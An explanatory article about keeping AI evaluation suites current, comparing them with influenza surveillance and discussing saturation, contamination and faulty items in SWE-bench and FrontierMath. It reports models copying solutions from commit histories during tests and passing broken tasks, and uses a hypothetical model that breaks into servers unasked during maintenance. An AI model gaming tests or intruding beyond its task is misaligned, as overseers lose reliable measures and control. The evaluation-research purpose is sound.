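# Continuously Refreshed Evaluation Suites for Fast-Moving AI Capabilities

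## What refreshed evaluation suites are and what they take from disease surveillance

A continuously refreshed evaluation suite is a set of tests for AI systems that its maintainers keep updating after release. They add, replace and retire items to keep pace with models that improve every few months and with uses that nobody foresaw at release. The purpose is to notice early when a model gains a dangerous ability or begins to behave dangerously. Public health has worked on a similar problem for decades. Influenza viruses keep changing, laboratories can examine only a small sample of infections, and vaccine makers need to know which strains to target months before the season starts.

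### What an evaluation measures

An AI evaluation gives a system a task under known conditions and scores the result. Its smallest unit is the item, which is one test question, task or simulated situation with a rule for scoring it. A suite is a set of items that evaluators run together. To test whether a model can break into computers, for example, one item might be a simulated server with a planted security flaw and a secret string of characters stored behind it. The model gets a command line and passes if it returns the string. A hundred such servers, each with a different flaw, would make a suite.

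That suite measures a capability, which is what a system can do when it has good tools and is asked to do it. A propensity is how often a system behaves in a certain way under stated conditions. An evaluator could measure one by giving the model an ordinary maintenance job on the same servers and counting the share of runs in which it breaks in somewhere without being told to. A model may be expert at breaking in but almost never do it unasked, or be bad at it and try constantly. A capability score depends on elicitation (the prompting, tools, training and computing effort that evaluators use to bring out what a system can do), so a low score may result from inadequate elicitation. A propensity measurement holds only for conditions like those of the test.

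Developers and governments base decisions on these results. Many of these decisions depend on a danger threshold, a level of capability or behaviour at which a developer or authority has said it will act. *An Early Warning System for AI-Powered Threats to National Security* (Kraprayoon, O'Brien and Ee, 2024) gives examples of what such action could be. A developer can restrict access to the model. A government can use the new capability defensively, or tighten export controls to keep it from adversaries. These actions take preparation, so the timing of a result matters as well as its accuracy.

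Suites lose value with age in different ways, and evaluators have separate terms for them. Contamination occurs when a model is exposed to test items or their answers, which inflates its score relative to its ability. If someone posts solutions to the hundred servers online and a developer trains its next model on that page, the model may pass from memory.

A suite is saturated when the best models score near the maximum and the suite no longer distinguishes between them. Fixed suites saturate quickly. A score of 98 servers out of 100 shows that a model is good at this kind of server, but not how much further its ability extends.

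An evaluation suite goes stale when it loses relevance or signal as systems and threats change. For example, its planted flaws may be in software that hardly anyone still runs, or its items may assume a single model at a command line when attackers now use teams of agents.

Coverage is the share of relevant dangers, severity levels and conditions of use that a suite tests. A suite that tests only web servers does not cover telephones or power stations, and improving its existing items will not change that.

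### The parts of a surveillance system

Disease surveillance begins with a case definition, a rule for which patients a clinic counts. The World Health Organization (WHO) defines influenza-like illness on its *Global Influenza Programme* page as an acute respiratory infection with a measured fever of at least 38 °C and a cough, starting within the last ten days. The rule is crude, because other microbes cause the same symptoms and some people with influenza never run a fever. WHO's *Global Epidemiological Surveillance Standards for Influenza* (2013) explains that a more sensitive definition captures more true cases but requires testing many people who have something else, while a more specific one misses more cases and may bias the picture. WHO accepts that its rule will miss cases because the purpose is to follow trends, and it recommends laboratory tests for all patients who fit the definition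 or a systematically chosen share of them.

The counts come from sentinel sites, a limited number of clinics and hospitals that report routinely and ideally represent the wider population. For common conditions, WHO finds that collecting reports from every clinic generally adds little to what a well-designed sentinel system provides, takes far more resources, and makes it hard to keep the data prompt and reliable.

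Laboratories then sequence the virus from some of the positive samples to find out which variant, or distinct lineage, each patient carried. Two patients with the same fever may carry lineages that respond quite differently to the same vaccine, and a count of fevers would not show this difference.

The remaining part is the alert, which prompts an investigation when routine reports depart from the baseline for a normal season. In *Infectious disease surveillance needs for the United States*, a review of lessons from COVID-19, Lipsitch, Bassett and colleagues (2024) describe a trade-off between raising alarms early and avoiding too many false ones. They argue that in most situations a large share of alarms must turn out to be true, because responding to frequent false alarms is expensive. They also say that much more work is needed on how to combine several signals into a decision to escalate.

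The same review separates two goals that are often lumped together as "surveillance". Early warning aims to detect a threat that has not arrived or has barely begun, for instance through wastewater from international flights, records of absenteeism or informal messages between doctors. Surveillance for decision making starts once an outbreak is under way. It tracks new infections, prevalence (the share of a population that has a trait) and the properties of the pathogen, so that officials can decide when to scale measures up or down or whether to change a vaccine. A system built for decision making may work badly for early warning. WHO notes that its own sentinel standards do not describe a system for rapid detection of novel strains. Rapid detection depends on somebody noticing an unusual event while it is still small and local, and reporting it at once.

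The distinction matters for AI testing too. A sentinel test is a small, inexpensive test that evaluators run often and on many variants to signal a need for fuller testing. A variant is a distinct version of an AI system, such as a release, a fine-tune or a model with new tools. A sentinel test can track a behaviour that somebody has already defined, but it will miss any behaviour that none of its items cover, however often it runs. Evaluators therefore need another source of early warning for unfamiliar behaviours.

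### The influenza network as a refresh cycle

WHO's Global Influenza Surveillance and Response System has tracked influenza viruses since 1952 and runs a refresh cycle on a fixed calendar. National Influenza Centres, which numbered more than 140 in the 2013 standards, collect and test samples from patients. They cannot send every sample on for full study, so the Pan American Health Organization's *Operational guidance for sharing seasonal influenza viruses with WHO Collaborating Centres* directs them to choose a subset from the last four to eight weeks, giving priority to viruses whose subtype they cannot determine, clinically significant cases and unusual outbreaks. The chosen samples go to the Collaborating Centres, of which WHO lists seven.

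Scientists there characterise each virus in two ways. They sequence the gene for haemagglutinin, a surface protein that antibodies recognise, and place the virus on a family tree. They also measure how different the virus looks to an immune system. To do this, they infect ferrets with a reference virus, draw serum from them, and find the highest dilution of the serum that still blocks the new virus in a laboratory assay. This dilution is called the titre, and a high titre means that antibodies against the reference virus still recognise the new one.

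WHO's *Recommended composition of influenza virus vaccines* (2026) gives an example of a mismatch. The northern hemisphere vaccine for the 2025–2026 season included an H3N2 strain, A/Croatia/10136RV/2023. Serum against that strain had a titre of 320 for the strain itself but 40 or less for all six test viruses from subclade K, a new branch of H3N2. Serum against a subclade K virus had titres of 320 to 1,280 for the same six.

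WHO convenes experts to review such results twice a year, in February for the northern hemisphere and in September for the southern. The agenda for the September 2026 meeting also includes global influenza activity, tests on the blood of vaccinated people, and a separate review of animal influenza viruses that might cause a pandemic (WHO, 2026). The experts recommend vaccine strains, national or regional authorities approve them, and manufacturers begin production.

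Subclade K shows how slow a fixed calendar can be. Researchers first reported it in October 2025, after manufacturers had already distributed that season's northern vaccine, according to *WHO updates all 3 viral strains* from CIDRAP, the University of Minnesota's infectious-disease centre. A month earlier, WHO's *Recommended composition of influenza virus vaccines* (2025) had selected an H3N2 strain from an older branch for the 2026 southern vaccine. The experts recommended a subclade K strain in February 2026, and production takes at least six months. The lag from first report to first matched injections was therefore roughly ten months or more, with about four spent waiting for the next northern meeting and the rest on manufacture. An AI suite has the same two sources of delay, the interval between reviews and the time it takes to write and check new items, so shortening only one has a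 limited effect.

The old vaccine was 37% effective against subclade K infections that needed medical attention, according to an interim Canadian study reported by CIDRAP. That was not much below its usual effectiveness against H3N2 viruses. An outdated component can therefore keep some value, and a laboratory measure of mismatch does not show how much protection is lost in practice. A review also doesn't have to change anything. In February 2026 the experts replaced all three strains of the previous northern vaccine. CIDRAP's *WHO selects viruses for 2027 southern hemisphere flu shots* reports that in September they recommended the February strains again.

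Coverage is the network's weak point. In *United States Centers for Disease Control and Prevention support for influenza surveillance*, McCarron, Kondor and colleagues (2022) found that in 2019 only eight of 17 transmission zones sent the Collaborating Centres enough specimens before the vaccine meeting to identify antigenic variants reliably. Among the countries they studied, Eastern Asia had 26% of the population and 69% of the specimens tested, while Southern Asia had 34% of the population and 4% of the specimens. Sampling tracked laboratory capacity more closely than population. An AI suite can have the same bias if its items are concentrated in areas where items are easy to write.

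### What corresponds to what

The table pairs each part of disease surveillance with its nearest counterpart in AI testing. The last column shows whether each pairing reflects existing practice, a proposal, or only an illustrative analogy.

| Part of disease surveillance | AI counterpart | Main mismatch | Standing for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case definition | The scoring rule of an item; for events in the world, a definition of an AI incident | A laboratory test can confirm influenza independently of the symptoms. Many scoring rules have no second test behind them. | In use |
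| Sentinel sites | Sentinel tests, run often on many variants | Patients come to a clinic on their own. An evaluator has to bring the behaviour out, and weak elicitation looks the same as safety. | Analogy |
| Sequencing of selected samples | A record of the exact version and tools, with full testing of selected versions | A sequence places a virus in a lineage. A version name may show neither what changed nor what the model can now do. | Full tests of leading models in use; systematic sampling of variants an analogy |
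| Detection while an outbreak is small | Testing before release | A pathogen spreads from host to host. A model version can reach all its users at once. | In use at leading developers |
| Baseline and alert | A danger threshold, with a rule for whom to inform | Past seasons supply a baseline for influenza. Each new generation of models shifts the baseline. | Thresholds in use; a shared alert channel a proposal |
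| Revision of vaccine strains | Refresh of a suite | Publishing a vaccine strain does not spoil it. Publishing an item can contaminate it. | In use for single suites; a common calendar an analogy |

The difference between how diseases and models spread probably matters most. Health authorities try to catch an outbreak while it involves few people in one place, when they can still contain it. A model that a company runs on its own servers has no such stage, because all its users may have it on the day of release. Monitoring that begins at release therefore begins late, and more depends on testing beforehand. But the company can withdraw or repair a hosted model everywhere within hours, which health authorities cannot do with a virus. Models with downloadable weights spread more like a disease, because users pass copies and fine-tuned versions to one another and nobody can recall them.

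Unlike influenza patients, people who want to misuse a model have reason to defeat the monitoring. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) acknowledges that adversarial actors can circumvent most methods for tracking how AI systems spread and how people use them. Monitoring can also fail without adversaries. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) notes that models and users change together, so a monitor's signals may degrade and trigger the wrong response. If so, the monitoring signals need refreshing along with the test items.

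An AI evaluator who runs a model 1,000 times on the same item knows the denominator exactly, which is an advantage over epidemiologists. During COVID-19, according to Lipsitch and colleagues, the relation between reported cases and true infections kept changing with the supply of tests and people's reasons for taking them. The evaluator is still uncertain whether the 1,000 runs resemble the conditions that matter.

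### Where the transfer comes from

The early-warning idea entered AI policy mainly through computer security. The 2024 memo by Kraprayoon and colleagues, published by the Federation of American Scientists, draws on coordinated vulnerability disclosure, in which people who find a software flaw report it privately so that others can prepare a defence before it becomes public. According to the memo, companies were already testing their most advanced models for dual-use capabilities, meaning abilities such as hacking or help with biological weapons that could seriously threaten security or public health. But it was unclear what should happen when a test found one. The finder might publish too early, or stay silent for fear of liability or of leaking trade secrets.

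Their remedy assigns three roles. Finders, such as company staff, government evaluators and independent researchers, are the people who could identify a dangerous capability first. A coordinator receives their reports, sorts them by urgency and sends them on. Defenders, mainly government agencies and the AI companies themselves, take countermeasures in working groups, with one lead agency for each type of risk. Threats that could kill hundreds or thousands of people would go to the president and the National Security Council. They proposed that the coordinator be an office in the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the US Commerce Department that administers export controls, with 15 staff and an initial budget of $8 million a year. The office would handle between 100 and 1,000 reports annually.

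Kraprayoon and colleagues focus on capabilities rather than concrete incidents because a capability can be reported before anyone has been harmed. They wanted to start with a lean "fire alarm" suited to large jumps in ability, then add finer continuous monitoring once there was firmer evidence of danger. That order made sense given their judgement in June 2024 that the models of the day raised no immediate concern, but both the judgement and the models are now dated. The bureau's reporting powers at the time came from Executive Order 14110, which they warned a later administration might overturn, and President Trump revoked it in January 2025. The memo focuses on getting results to the people who can act on them and leaves the tests themselves largely to the finders, so the timeliness of such an office would depend on how current the evaluation suites are.

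Ideas from epidemiology itself came in later, through work on AI incidents. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) sorts types of incident into phases like those of an epidemic, and calls the exercise exploratory. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) borrows standard case definitions and the separation of harm from exposure. *AI Epidemiology* (Tempest-Walters, 2025) proposes population-level surveillance of AI outputs, arguing that epidemiologists could intervene on statistical evidence before anyone understood the molecular mechanism of a disease. These works mostly concern systems already in use. Extending the analogy to a suite whose items change as vaccine strains do has less support than the incident work.

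Some of the groundwork exists. OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* gives definitions, published in May 2024, that distinguish an AI incident, in which harm occurs, from an AI hazard, in which harm could occur. OECD's *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* adds 29 criteria for describing an event, similar to a standard form for describing a patient. The EU and California require some reporting of serious incidents, but Mengesha and colleagues find these requirements narrow and see no agreed method for analysing the reports. There are still only proposals, such as *When should an AI incident trigger an international response*, for deciding when an incident in one country should trigger a response in others. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* describes many tools for the wider monitoring of AI systems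 but large gaps in their application, and names standardisation and integration as the biggest barrier.

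## How a fixed test suite stops being informative

Suppose nobody refreshes the suite of 100 simulated servers, and over two years the best score climbs from 20 to 80 and then stays there. Models may have become better at breaking in, or they may have picked up published solutions during training. The plateau may mark the limit of their skill, or the last 20 servers may be faulty, with security flaws that no intruder could use or a scoring program that rejects the right string.

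Maintainers need to know which of these has happened because each problem needs a different fix. If the items have become too easy for current models, the suite needs harder ones. If the items have appeared in training data, it needs better secrecy and new items, which don't have to be harder. Faulty items need to be corrected or deleted, since adding harder items doesn't fix them. All three problems can affect one suite at once, and a single overall score combines their effects.

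A faulty scoring rule can understate a model's ability by rejecting correct work or overstate it by accepting incomplete work. Understating ability is the worse mistake in a suite meant to detect dangerous abilities.

### Difficulty, exposure and the value of an item

Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, offer a simple model of the first two causes. They treat a published score s as a signal of a system's true quality q:

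s = q + ξ + ε/B

Here ξ is a systematic bias, for instance from contamination, ε is random noise, and B is the validity of the suite. The noise in the score grows as B falls. B is a weighted sum over the items, and each item contributes

φ(θ − c) × (1 − z)

where θ is the item's difficulty, c is the capability of the best current models, and z is the item's exposure, on a scale from 0 to 1. Exposure rises when an item leaks, when close variants circulate, or when developers tune their systems to its format. The function φ peaks where difficulty equals the frontier capability and falls away on both sides. An item that every leading model passes cannot rank them, and neither can an item that they all fail.

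In a hypothetical suite of 100 equally weighted items, all unexposed and at the frontier, B is scaled to 1. If models improve until 80 of the items contribute nothing, B falls to 0.2 and the random error in the score is five times larger than at the start. If the other 20 items are also half exposed, B falls to 0.1 and the error is ten times larger than at the start. The maintainers could still report scores to a tenth of a point, and they couldn't tell from the scores alone that the error had grown.

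Esposito and Zhang conclude that the remaining information is concentrated in the hardest items, which are also the most expensive to replace. Their cost data cover more than a thousand credentialed professionals on the platform of micro1, a company that supplies expert labour. These data concern the price of expertise and do not test the formula. The company also benefits if buyers believe that experts are scarce.

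Raising B reduces the random noise but not the bias ξ, so adding sound items to a contaminated suite makes its score more precise but no more accurate. The formula for an item's contribution has no term for faults. An item with a wrong answer key looks like a very hard item because every honest attempt fails. Maintainers who focus on items that models still get wrong will therefore collect faulty items along with hard ones.

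### Saturation across 60 benchmarks

*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) reports the broadest measurement so far, covering 60 benchmarks, which are published suites that developers use to compare models. It defines a benchmark as saturated when the top models are statistically indistinguishable and score near its ceiling. If they cluster well below the ceiling, the paper calls this stagnation, which a better model may end.

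Their saturation index uses the scores of the first and fifth models on a leaderboard, s₁ and s₅:

S = exp(−R²), where R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE

SE is the standard error of the difference, √[(s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅)) / m], and m is the effective number of items. An S near 1 means the gap is small compared with the noise, and an S near 0 means the models' scores clearly differ. By default, the researchers set m to the square root of the number of items n, rather than to n itself, because their benchmarks range from a few dozen items to several hundred thousand, and the largest would otherwise almost always look unsaturated.

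To choose the benchmarks, the researchers reviewed 61 reports that major developers issued between January 2022 and November 2025, and searched widely cited papers. They kept text-only benchmarks with usable leaderboards. Benchmarks from developers' reports had to appear in at least five of those reports. The researchers then added others to fill gaps, such as languages other than English.

Twenty-nine of the 60 had high or very high saturation (an S of at least 0.7), and 14 of these reached 0.9. The paper's example leaderboards list models from 2025, such as o3 and GPT-5. Newer models have since overtaken them, so the count is probably too low now.

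Age and the number of items were the most consistent predictors of saturation in a regression that included all the recorded properties, though both results are weaker than that suggests. The saturated share rose from 42.9% among benchmarks less than two years old to 54.5% among those older than five, but this trend was not statistically significant on its own. The way the benchmarks were selected may have weakened the trend. Developers tend to stop reporting a benchmark that no longer separates their models, so the most saturated ones may have dropped out of the sample.

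The effect of size is partly arithmetic, because the standard error formula includes the number of items. For the same scores, a larger benchmark automatically gets a lower S. Larger suites can detect smaller differences, which is a good reason to build them, but the regression is not independent evidence that size slows ageing.

Private test sets showed no detectable advantage over public ones, but only four of the 60 benchmarks were private. If private benchmarks saturated at the same rate as the whole sample, there would be a 7% chance that none of the four had saturated. Even that result would have been weak evidence of protection, so the study cannot settle whether secrecy helps. Secrecy guards against contamination, but a private suite can still saturate because models have actually improved.

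Other supposed safeguards also made little difference. Benchmarks with free-form answers were as saturated as multiple-choice ones. Multilingual benchmarks looked more durable than English ones, but they were 16 months younger on average. Benchmarks written by experts were less saturated than others of comparable age, though the researchers warn that age still confounds this comparison.

Akhtar and Reuel argue in their conference slides for *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026) that fixed lists of benchmarks in rules and standards are especially vulnerable, because benchmarks often go stale faster than officials can update the lists. The worst case is a saturated benchmark with known faults, since it creates false confidence that the question of a model's capability is settled.

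### Using the index to retire a suite

A rule that retires a suite when S reaches a fixed threshold, such as 0.7, can give opposite decisions on the same model answers, depending on the effective number of items used to calculate S. In an invented suite of 500 items, the best model scores 80.9% and the fifth scores 78.0%. With the default setting, the effective number of items is √500, or about 22. The standard error of the difference is then 0.121, R is 0.029 / 0.121 = 0.24, and S is about 0.94, which counts as very high saturation, so the rule retires the suite. With all 500 items counted, the standard error is 0.0255, R is 1.14, and S is about 0.28, which counts as low saturation, so the rule keeps the suite.

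Real benchmarks shift as much. Akhtar and colleagues publish the score gaps and standard errors for five benchmarks. The last column here comes from rescaling those errors to count every item.

| Benchmark | Items | Gap between first and fifth model, in points | S by default | S with all items counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 500 | 1.0 | 0.92 | 0.14 |
| LiveBench (mixed tasks, regularly updated) | 1,000 | 1.1 | 0.99 | 0.70 |
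| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 1,000 | 3.9 | 0.77 | below 0.001 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 817 | 6.7 | 0.55 | below 0.001 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 2,500 | 11.4 | 0.22 | below 0.001 |

Only 18.3% of the 60 benchmarks stayed in the same category, out of five, when the researchers counted every item, and only 48.3% did when they compared the first model with the third instead of the fifth. The order of the benchmarks was much steadier, with a rank correlation of 0.92 in both checks. An organisation that maintains many suites can therefore use S to decide which to examine first, provided that it computes S the same way for all of them. There is much less support for judging a single suite by a fixed cut-off.

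The square-root formula makes sense for comparing benchmarks of very different sizes. Someone who maintains a single suite doesn't need it and can estimate the noise directly, by running each model several times and recomputing the scores on random resamples of the items. If items come in clusters, such as ten tasks from one software project, resampling whole clusters avoids counting them as ten independent pieces of evidence. The formula also treats two models' scores as independent, but models tested on the same items tend to fail the same ones, so the difference between their scores is usually less noisy than the formula implies. Comparing the models item by item accounts for this.

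A low S does not mean that the models are distinguishable, either. The usual 95% test, which Akhtar and colleagues also describe, requires a gap of 1.96 standard errors, or an S of about 0.02. In the invented suite, the gap is only 1.14 standard errors even with all 500 items counted.

A more serious problem is that the formula does not include the maximum possible score. LiveBench got an S of 0.99 although its best models scored only about 79%, which the researchers interpreted as probable stagnation. LiveBench's regular updates did not keep the leading models' scores apart, so new items alone are not enough. In the opposite case, one model scores 100% and the rest score far lower. S is then low, but the suite can no longer measure improvement in the leader. For a suite used to detect when a model crosses a danger threshold, the leader's score matters much more than the spread among the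 top five.

S is still only a proposed tool for managing suites. Akhtar and colleagues recommend that designers write down criteria for revising or retiring a benchmark before release, and the slides mention a live saturation monitor as a future possibility. OpenAI and the research group Epoch AI acted on audits of individual items when they retired and repaired two of the best-known suites.

### SWE-bench Verified and its successor

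SWE-bench, released in 2023, turns past changes to open-source software into test items. The model receives a bug report or feature request from one of 12 Python projects, along with the code from before the original change. It writes its own change, and hidden tests check the result. Those tests come from the original change, so whoever wrote them had one particular solution in mind.

In 2024, OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of these problems, with three engineers on each, and released 500 that passed the review under the name SWE-bench Verified. This set became a standard measure of autonomous programming, an ability OpenAI also tracks under its Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for handling dangerous capabilities.

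OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) starts from a slowdown. Over six months the best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9%. To find out whether the models or the items were responsible, the company audited 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each one. They found material faults in 59.4%, which is 82 problems:

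- In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests insisted on details that the description did not mention. One required a function named `get_annotation`, and a correct repair that used any other name failed.
- In 18.8%, the tests checked for extra functions. One description covered a single bug, while its tests covered three.
- The other 5.1% had assorted faults.

OpenAI chose problems that a strong model had trouble with, so the 59.4% does not apply to all 500. But the 82 faulty problems make up 16.4% of the suite, so honest progress would probably stop at or below 83.6%, the most a model could score by solving every sound problem and none of these. The best models were already within three points of that. Much of the apparent slowdown in ability may have occurred because few sound problems were left to solve.

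Some models passed faulty items, which suggested contamination. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. The tests for one of them required an `edit_only` parameter that was missing from the task description. GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that the software had added such a parameter around version 4.1.

OpenAI then had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview about every problem in the suite, over 15 turns each, to see what they could recite. For some tasks, all three reproduced the original fix or exact details of the problem statement. Gemini could do this from a task's ID. The probes prove that the models had been exposed to particular tasks, but they do not show how many points that exposure added to their scores.

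Faults and contamination made each other worse in this suite. A function name that an item requires but doesn't state is very hard to guess and easy to remember, so the item tests memory. Every item, whatever its difficulty, came from public code, so Esposito and Zhang's argument that hard items leak less because specialists write them in controlled settings does not apply here.

OpenAI stopped reporting the score in February 2026 and recommended SWE-bench Pro, which has longer tasks. It had also tested SWE-bench Pro for memorisation and found fewer and milder cases, and no model could reproduce a complete fix from memory. In the announcement, OpenAI did not report a comparable audit for faulty items.

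Less than five months later the company withdrew the recommendation. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, the best pass rate on the suite's 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and about 30% of the tasks were broken. An automated filter had flagged 286 tasks. AI agents that could run the code reviewed them, and a researcher made the final judgement that 200 were broken. Engineers, working five to a task, classed 249 as broken. They found the same kinds of faults as in the older suite, along with misleading descriptions and tests so lax that incomplete work could pass.

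The pass rate and the fault rate can both be correct only if models passed broken tasks. The best model's pass rate of 80.3% amounts to 587 tasks. The agents judged only 531 tasks sound and the engineers only 482, so the model passed at least 56 broken tasks by the agents' count and 105 by the engineers'. Lax tests were the main fault in roughly 30 tasks by the agents' count and 69 by the engineers', too few to explain all of these passes. In the remaining cases, the model must have met requirements that were missing, misleading or needlessly specific, either by guessing well from the surrounding code or through prior exposure.

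Direct evidence shows that some models have been exposed to test solutions. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, had already dropped SWE-bench Pro after finding that models copied solutions from the projects' commit histories, the stored record of past changes to the code. Cleaning the training data would not prevent this contamination, because it happens during the test.

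A separate audit of the whole set, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, put the share of unsolvable tasks at 15–24%. This is lower than OpenAI's figure, but the two are compatible because OpenAI's also includes tasks that are too easy to pass. The auditor had reported the problem to the suite's maintainers and got no reply. A successor evidently needs the same checks for faults and leaks as the suite it replaces before developers move to it.

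### FrontierMath Tier 4 and the speed of ageing

FrontierMath is Epoch AI's collection of mathematics problems, nearly all unpublished, with answers that a program can check. Its hardest part, Tier 4, came out in July 2025 with 50 problems, mostly written by professors and postdoctoral researchers who each spent weeks on a small piece of research. The best score at the time was about 5%, and Epoch AI suggested on its page of sample problems that AI might not solve some of them for decades.

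In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4 and solved the only problem that no model had solved before, as the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI reported in *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026). Epoch AI declared the tier saturated, 14 months after its launch. By the end of September, GPT-6.1 Sol had scored 100% in an evaluation run by Epoch AI, according to LLM Reference's *FrontierMath Tier 4*. A maintainer who reviewed the tier once a year would have had one chance to act before it was saturated. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* also reports a score of 100% on ExploitBench, so suites for dangerous skills can become saturated too.

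The scores from 2025 and 2026 come from different versions of the test. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*, the limit on how much text a model may read and write per problem rose tenfold in November 2025 because models were increasingly hitting it. In June 2026, after an audit, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* corrected 12 of the 50 problems and removed seven. Of the remaining 43, two are public and the other 41 count towards the score, so each of those 41 is worth 2.4 points. GPT-6 Astra's score of 97.6% means it solved 40 of them.

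The corrections cannot account for the rise, because they left 31 problems unchanged. At launch, all models together had solved only three problems in the entire tier, so at most three of those 31. GPT-6 Astra missed at most one of them. The larger text allowance must have helped somewhat, though weaker models would have gained little from it on problems they could not begin.

The corrections do change how to read the middle scores in the record. On the old version, GPT-5 Pro scored 13% and GPT-5.4 Pro later scored 38%. On the corrected version, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 83.0% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 90.2%. GPT-5.4 Pro's 38% was 18 of the 48 private problems. If every faulty problem counted as a failure, it solved 18 of only about 30 sound problems, or 60%. Some of the rise from 38% to 83% may therefore have come from the corrections, and people who relied on the 38% may have underrated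 GPT-5.4 Pro.

OpenAI first noticed the errors in FrontierMath while testing its models, and found more than it had expected. Epoch AI then screened the problems with GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, and mathematicians reviewed them one by one. Across all four tiers, 42% of the problems had errors that needed to be addressed. In an earlier analysis, *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models*, Epoch AI knew of uncorrected errors in 2% of the problems, assumed 10% to be cautious, and inferred that a fifth of the benchmark was probably beyond the models of the day. That inference no longer holds, because the actual error rate was four times the cautious assumption. Faulty problems had been mistaken for hard ones, even though expert mathematicians had written and vetted the suite.

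Contamination was an obvious suspicion because OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and has 28 of the 48 private problems in the old version, along with their solutions. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of the problems OpenAI could see and 55% of those Epoch AI had held back. The difference was not statistically significant, and leakage would have produced the opposite pattern. Claude Fable 5's score of 90.2% is also evidence against contamination, since only OpenAI had privileged access. Jay Pantone, the mathematician who wrote the last problem to be solved, said that AI systems had previously looked for numerical shortcuts, but that GPT-6 Astra's solution was close to his own. FrontierMath stopped being informative mostly because the models got better at mathematics.

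A harder suite has already followed. *FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, collects 68 conjectures associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős that were open in August 2026. A system has to prove or disprove each one in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. No solutions were known when the conjectures were selected, so there were none to leak, and the suite has no answer key that could contain errors. Adamczewski and Bloom tested five systems with a budget of $300 per problem. GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 and the other four solved none.

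At its default setting, the saturation index is about 0.78, or "high saturation", for those results, which come from a new suite with a top score of 3%. Four of the five systems are indistinguishable because the items are too hard for them. Akhtar and colleagues would call this stagnation. The maintainers can wait for better models or add easier problems, but retiring the suite would be a mistake.

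## Choosing model versions and sample sizes to catch a rare behaviour

A suite of sound, current items can still miss a dangerous behaviour if evaluators run it too few times or on the wrong version of a model. If a model doing routine maintenance on the simulated servers breaks into a neighbouring machine in one run out of 1,000, a test of 100 runs has a 90% chance of missing this behaviour.

### The population behind a sample

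Evaluators have to choose a population before they can measure how common a behaviour is. The population may be the runs of a single version under stated conditions, such as all the maintenance jobs that customers give it. If some versions have a dangerous trait and others lack it, the population is the versions themselves.

There are far more model versions than product names. A developer saves checkpoints (copies of a model at successive stages of training) and releases only a few of them. Other people fine-tune the released ones by training them further on their own data. A company that gives a released model a new tool or a new system prompt (standing instructions that apply to every conversation) creates another variant without any training. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) analysed 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, a site where developers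 share them, which is too many for anyone to run a full suite on each one.

A named model variant may be only one of many outcomes its training could have produced. In *One Checkpoint, Many Runs*, Choi, Kang and Ahn (2026) define a model recipe as everything that determines a fine-tuned model except chance, including the base model, the data and the procedure. They took 36 recipes for detecting false answers by chatbots and trained each one 59 times. With one recipe, most of the detectors scored about 0.97, but roughly one in five fell below the required level, and several did little better than guessing. A customer whose supplier retrains that recipe has about a one in five chance of getting a failed detector, and may not notice, because a detector that flags nothing looks the same as one that has found nothing wrong. Choi and colleagues also surveyed the documentation of 300 fine-tuned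 models and found no training failure rates in any of it.

These failures were losses of skill rather than dangerous behaviours, but the sampling problem is the same. Running one checkpoint ten thousand times measures its behaviour precisely but gives very little information about what the next training run will produce.

### Using a family tree to choose variants

Researchers have begun to place models on family trees, as epidemiologists do with virus samples. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) defines a tree whose root is a pretrained model. Every other model has exactly one parent, the model it was fine-tuned from. The method assumes that no intermediate generation is missing. *Can a Crow Hatch a Falcon?* (2025) lists 143 models in the family of Qwen 2.5-7B, a Chinese open-weight model. Developers made some of them by averaging the parameters of several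 parents, which a single-parent tree cannot represent.

Evaluators can use a family tree for stratified sampling, which means dividing a population into groups and drawing from every group. In a hypothetical example, 1,000 variants form 50 branches of 20, and evaluators can test only 50 variants. All 20 members of one branch have inherited a dangerous trait. If the evaluators pick 50 variants at random from the whole population, they have a 35% chance of missing that branch. If they pick one from each branch, they are certain to find the trait, assuming the test works.

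The advantage depends on how consistently related models share the trait. If only ten of the 20 have it, picking one per branch succeeds half the time and a random sample succeeds about 40% of the time. Laufer and colleagues found that models in one family resemble each other more than unrelated models do. However, they compared metadata and documentation, such as licences and supported languages, so their finding doesn't show whether dangerous behaviours run in families to the same degree. Using lineage to sample for such behaviours is an illustration borrowed from epidemiology, not an established practice.

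Evaluators may want to test some branches more heavily than others, such as those with many users or new tools. They can still estimate the overall prevalence if they weight each branch's result by its share of the population. If users matter more than versions, they should weight by share of use instead, since one variant may handle more requests than the other 999 together.

### Changes that call for a retest

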